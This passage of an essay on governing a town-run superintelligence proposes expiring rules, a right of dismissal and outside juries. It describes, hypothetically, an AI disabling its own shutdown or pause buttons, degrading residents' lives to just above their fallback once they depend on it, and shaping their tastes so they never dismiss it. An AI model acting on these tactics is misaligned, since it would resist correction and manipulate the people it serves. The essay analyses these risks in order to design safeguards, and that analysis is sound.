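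Contented people may also never think of changing anything. One remedy is to make the rules expire. For example, the superintelligence's school programme could lapse every ten years, and teachers could plan the lessons for the next two years. This break would happen even if nobody asked for it, and the children taught during it could be compared with the others. Residents who trusted the superintelligence completely might vote to abolish the breaks, so the town could require two votes to do so, with one of the breaks between them.

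Finally, the residents could have the right to dismiss the superintelligence. This would address the first dimension, since they could dismiss a system that began to overrule votes. It would also partly answer the republican worry about living under a power that nobody controls. The developers' promises don't provide this right, because Anthropic's commitment on pausing Claude applies to requests from Anthropic. An AI built to maximise human power might not provide it either. Heitzig and Potham expect that their version would usually leave its pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because it couldn't help people once destroyed. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button too.

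The right to dismiss the superintelligence also gives people little control if they can't manage without it. Suppose the residents rate life with the superintelligence at 8 out of 10 and life without it at 6. It has to keep their rating above 6 or they will dismiss it. Thirty years later, nobody remembers how to run the buses or draft a ballot, and life without it would rate only 2. The superintelligence could then let life with it fall to 3 and still keep its position, as an agenda setter can win a larger budget when the fallback budget is low. To prevent this, the residents would have to keep running some of the buses and writing some of the ballots themselves, even though the superintelligence would do it better.

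Shaping what people want is an even greater threat to their right to dismiss the superintelligence, because people dismiss a system only when they are dissatisfied with it, and a superintelligence that shapes their tastes can keep them satisfied. The residents could let a jury from elsewhere call a vote on dismissal, since its members would have something closer to the relative autonomy that Lukes required. This safeguard would last only as long as there were places the superintelligence didn't run.
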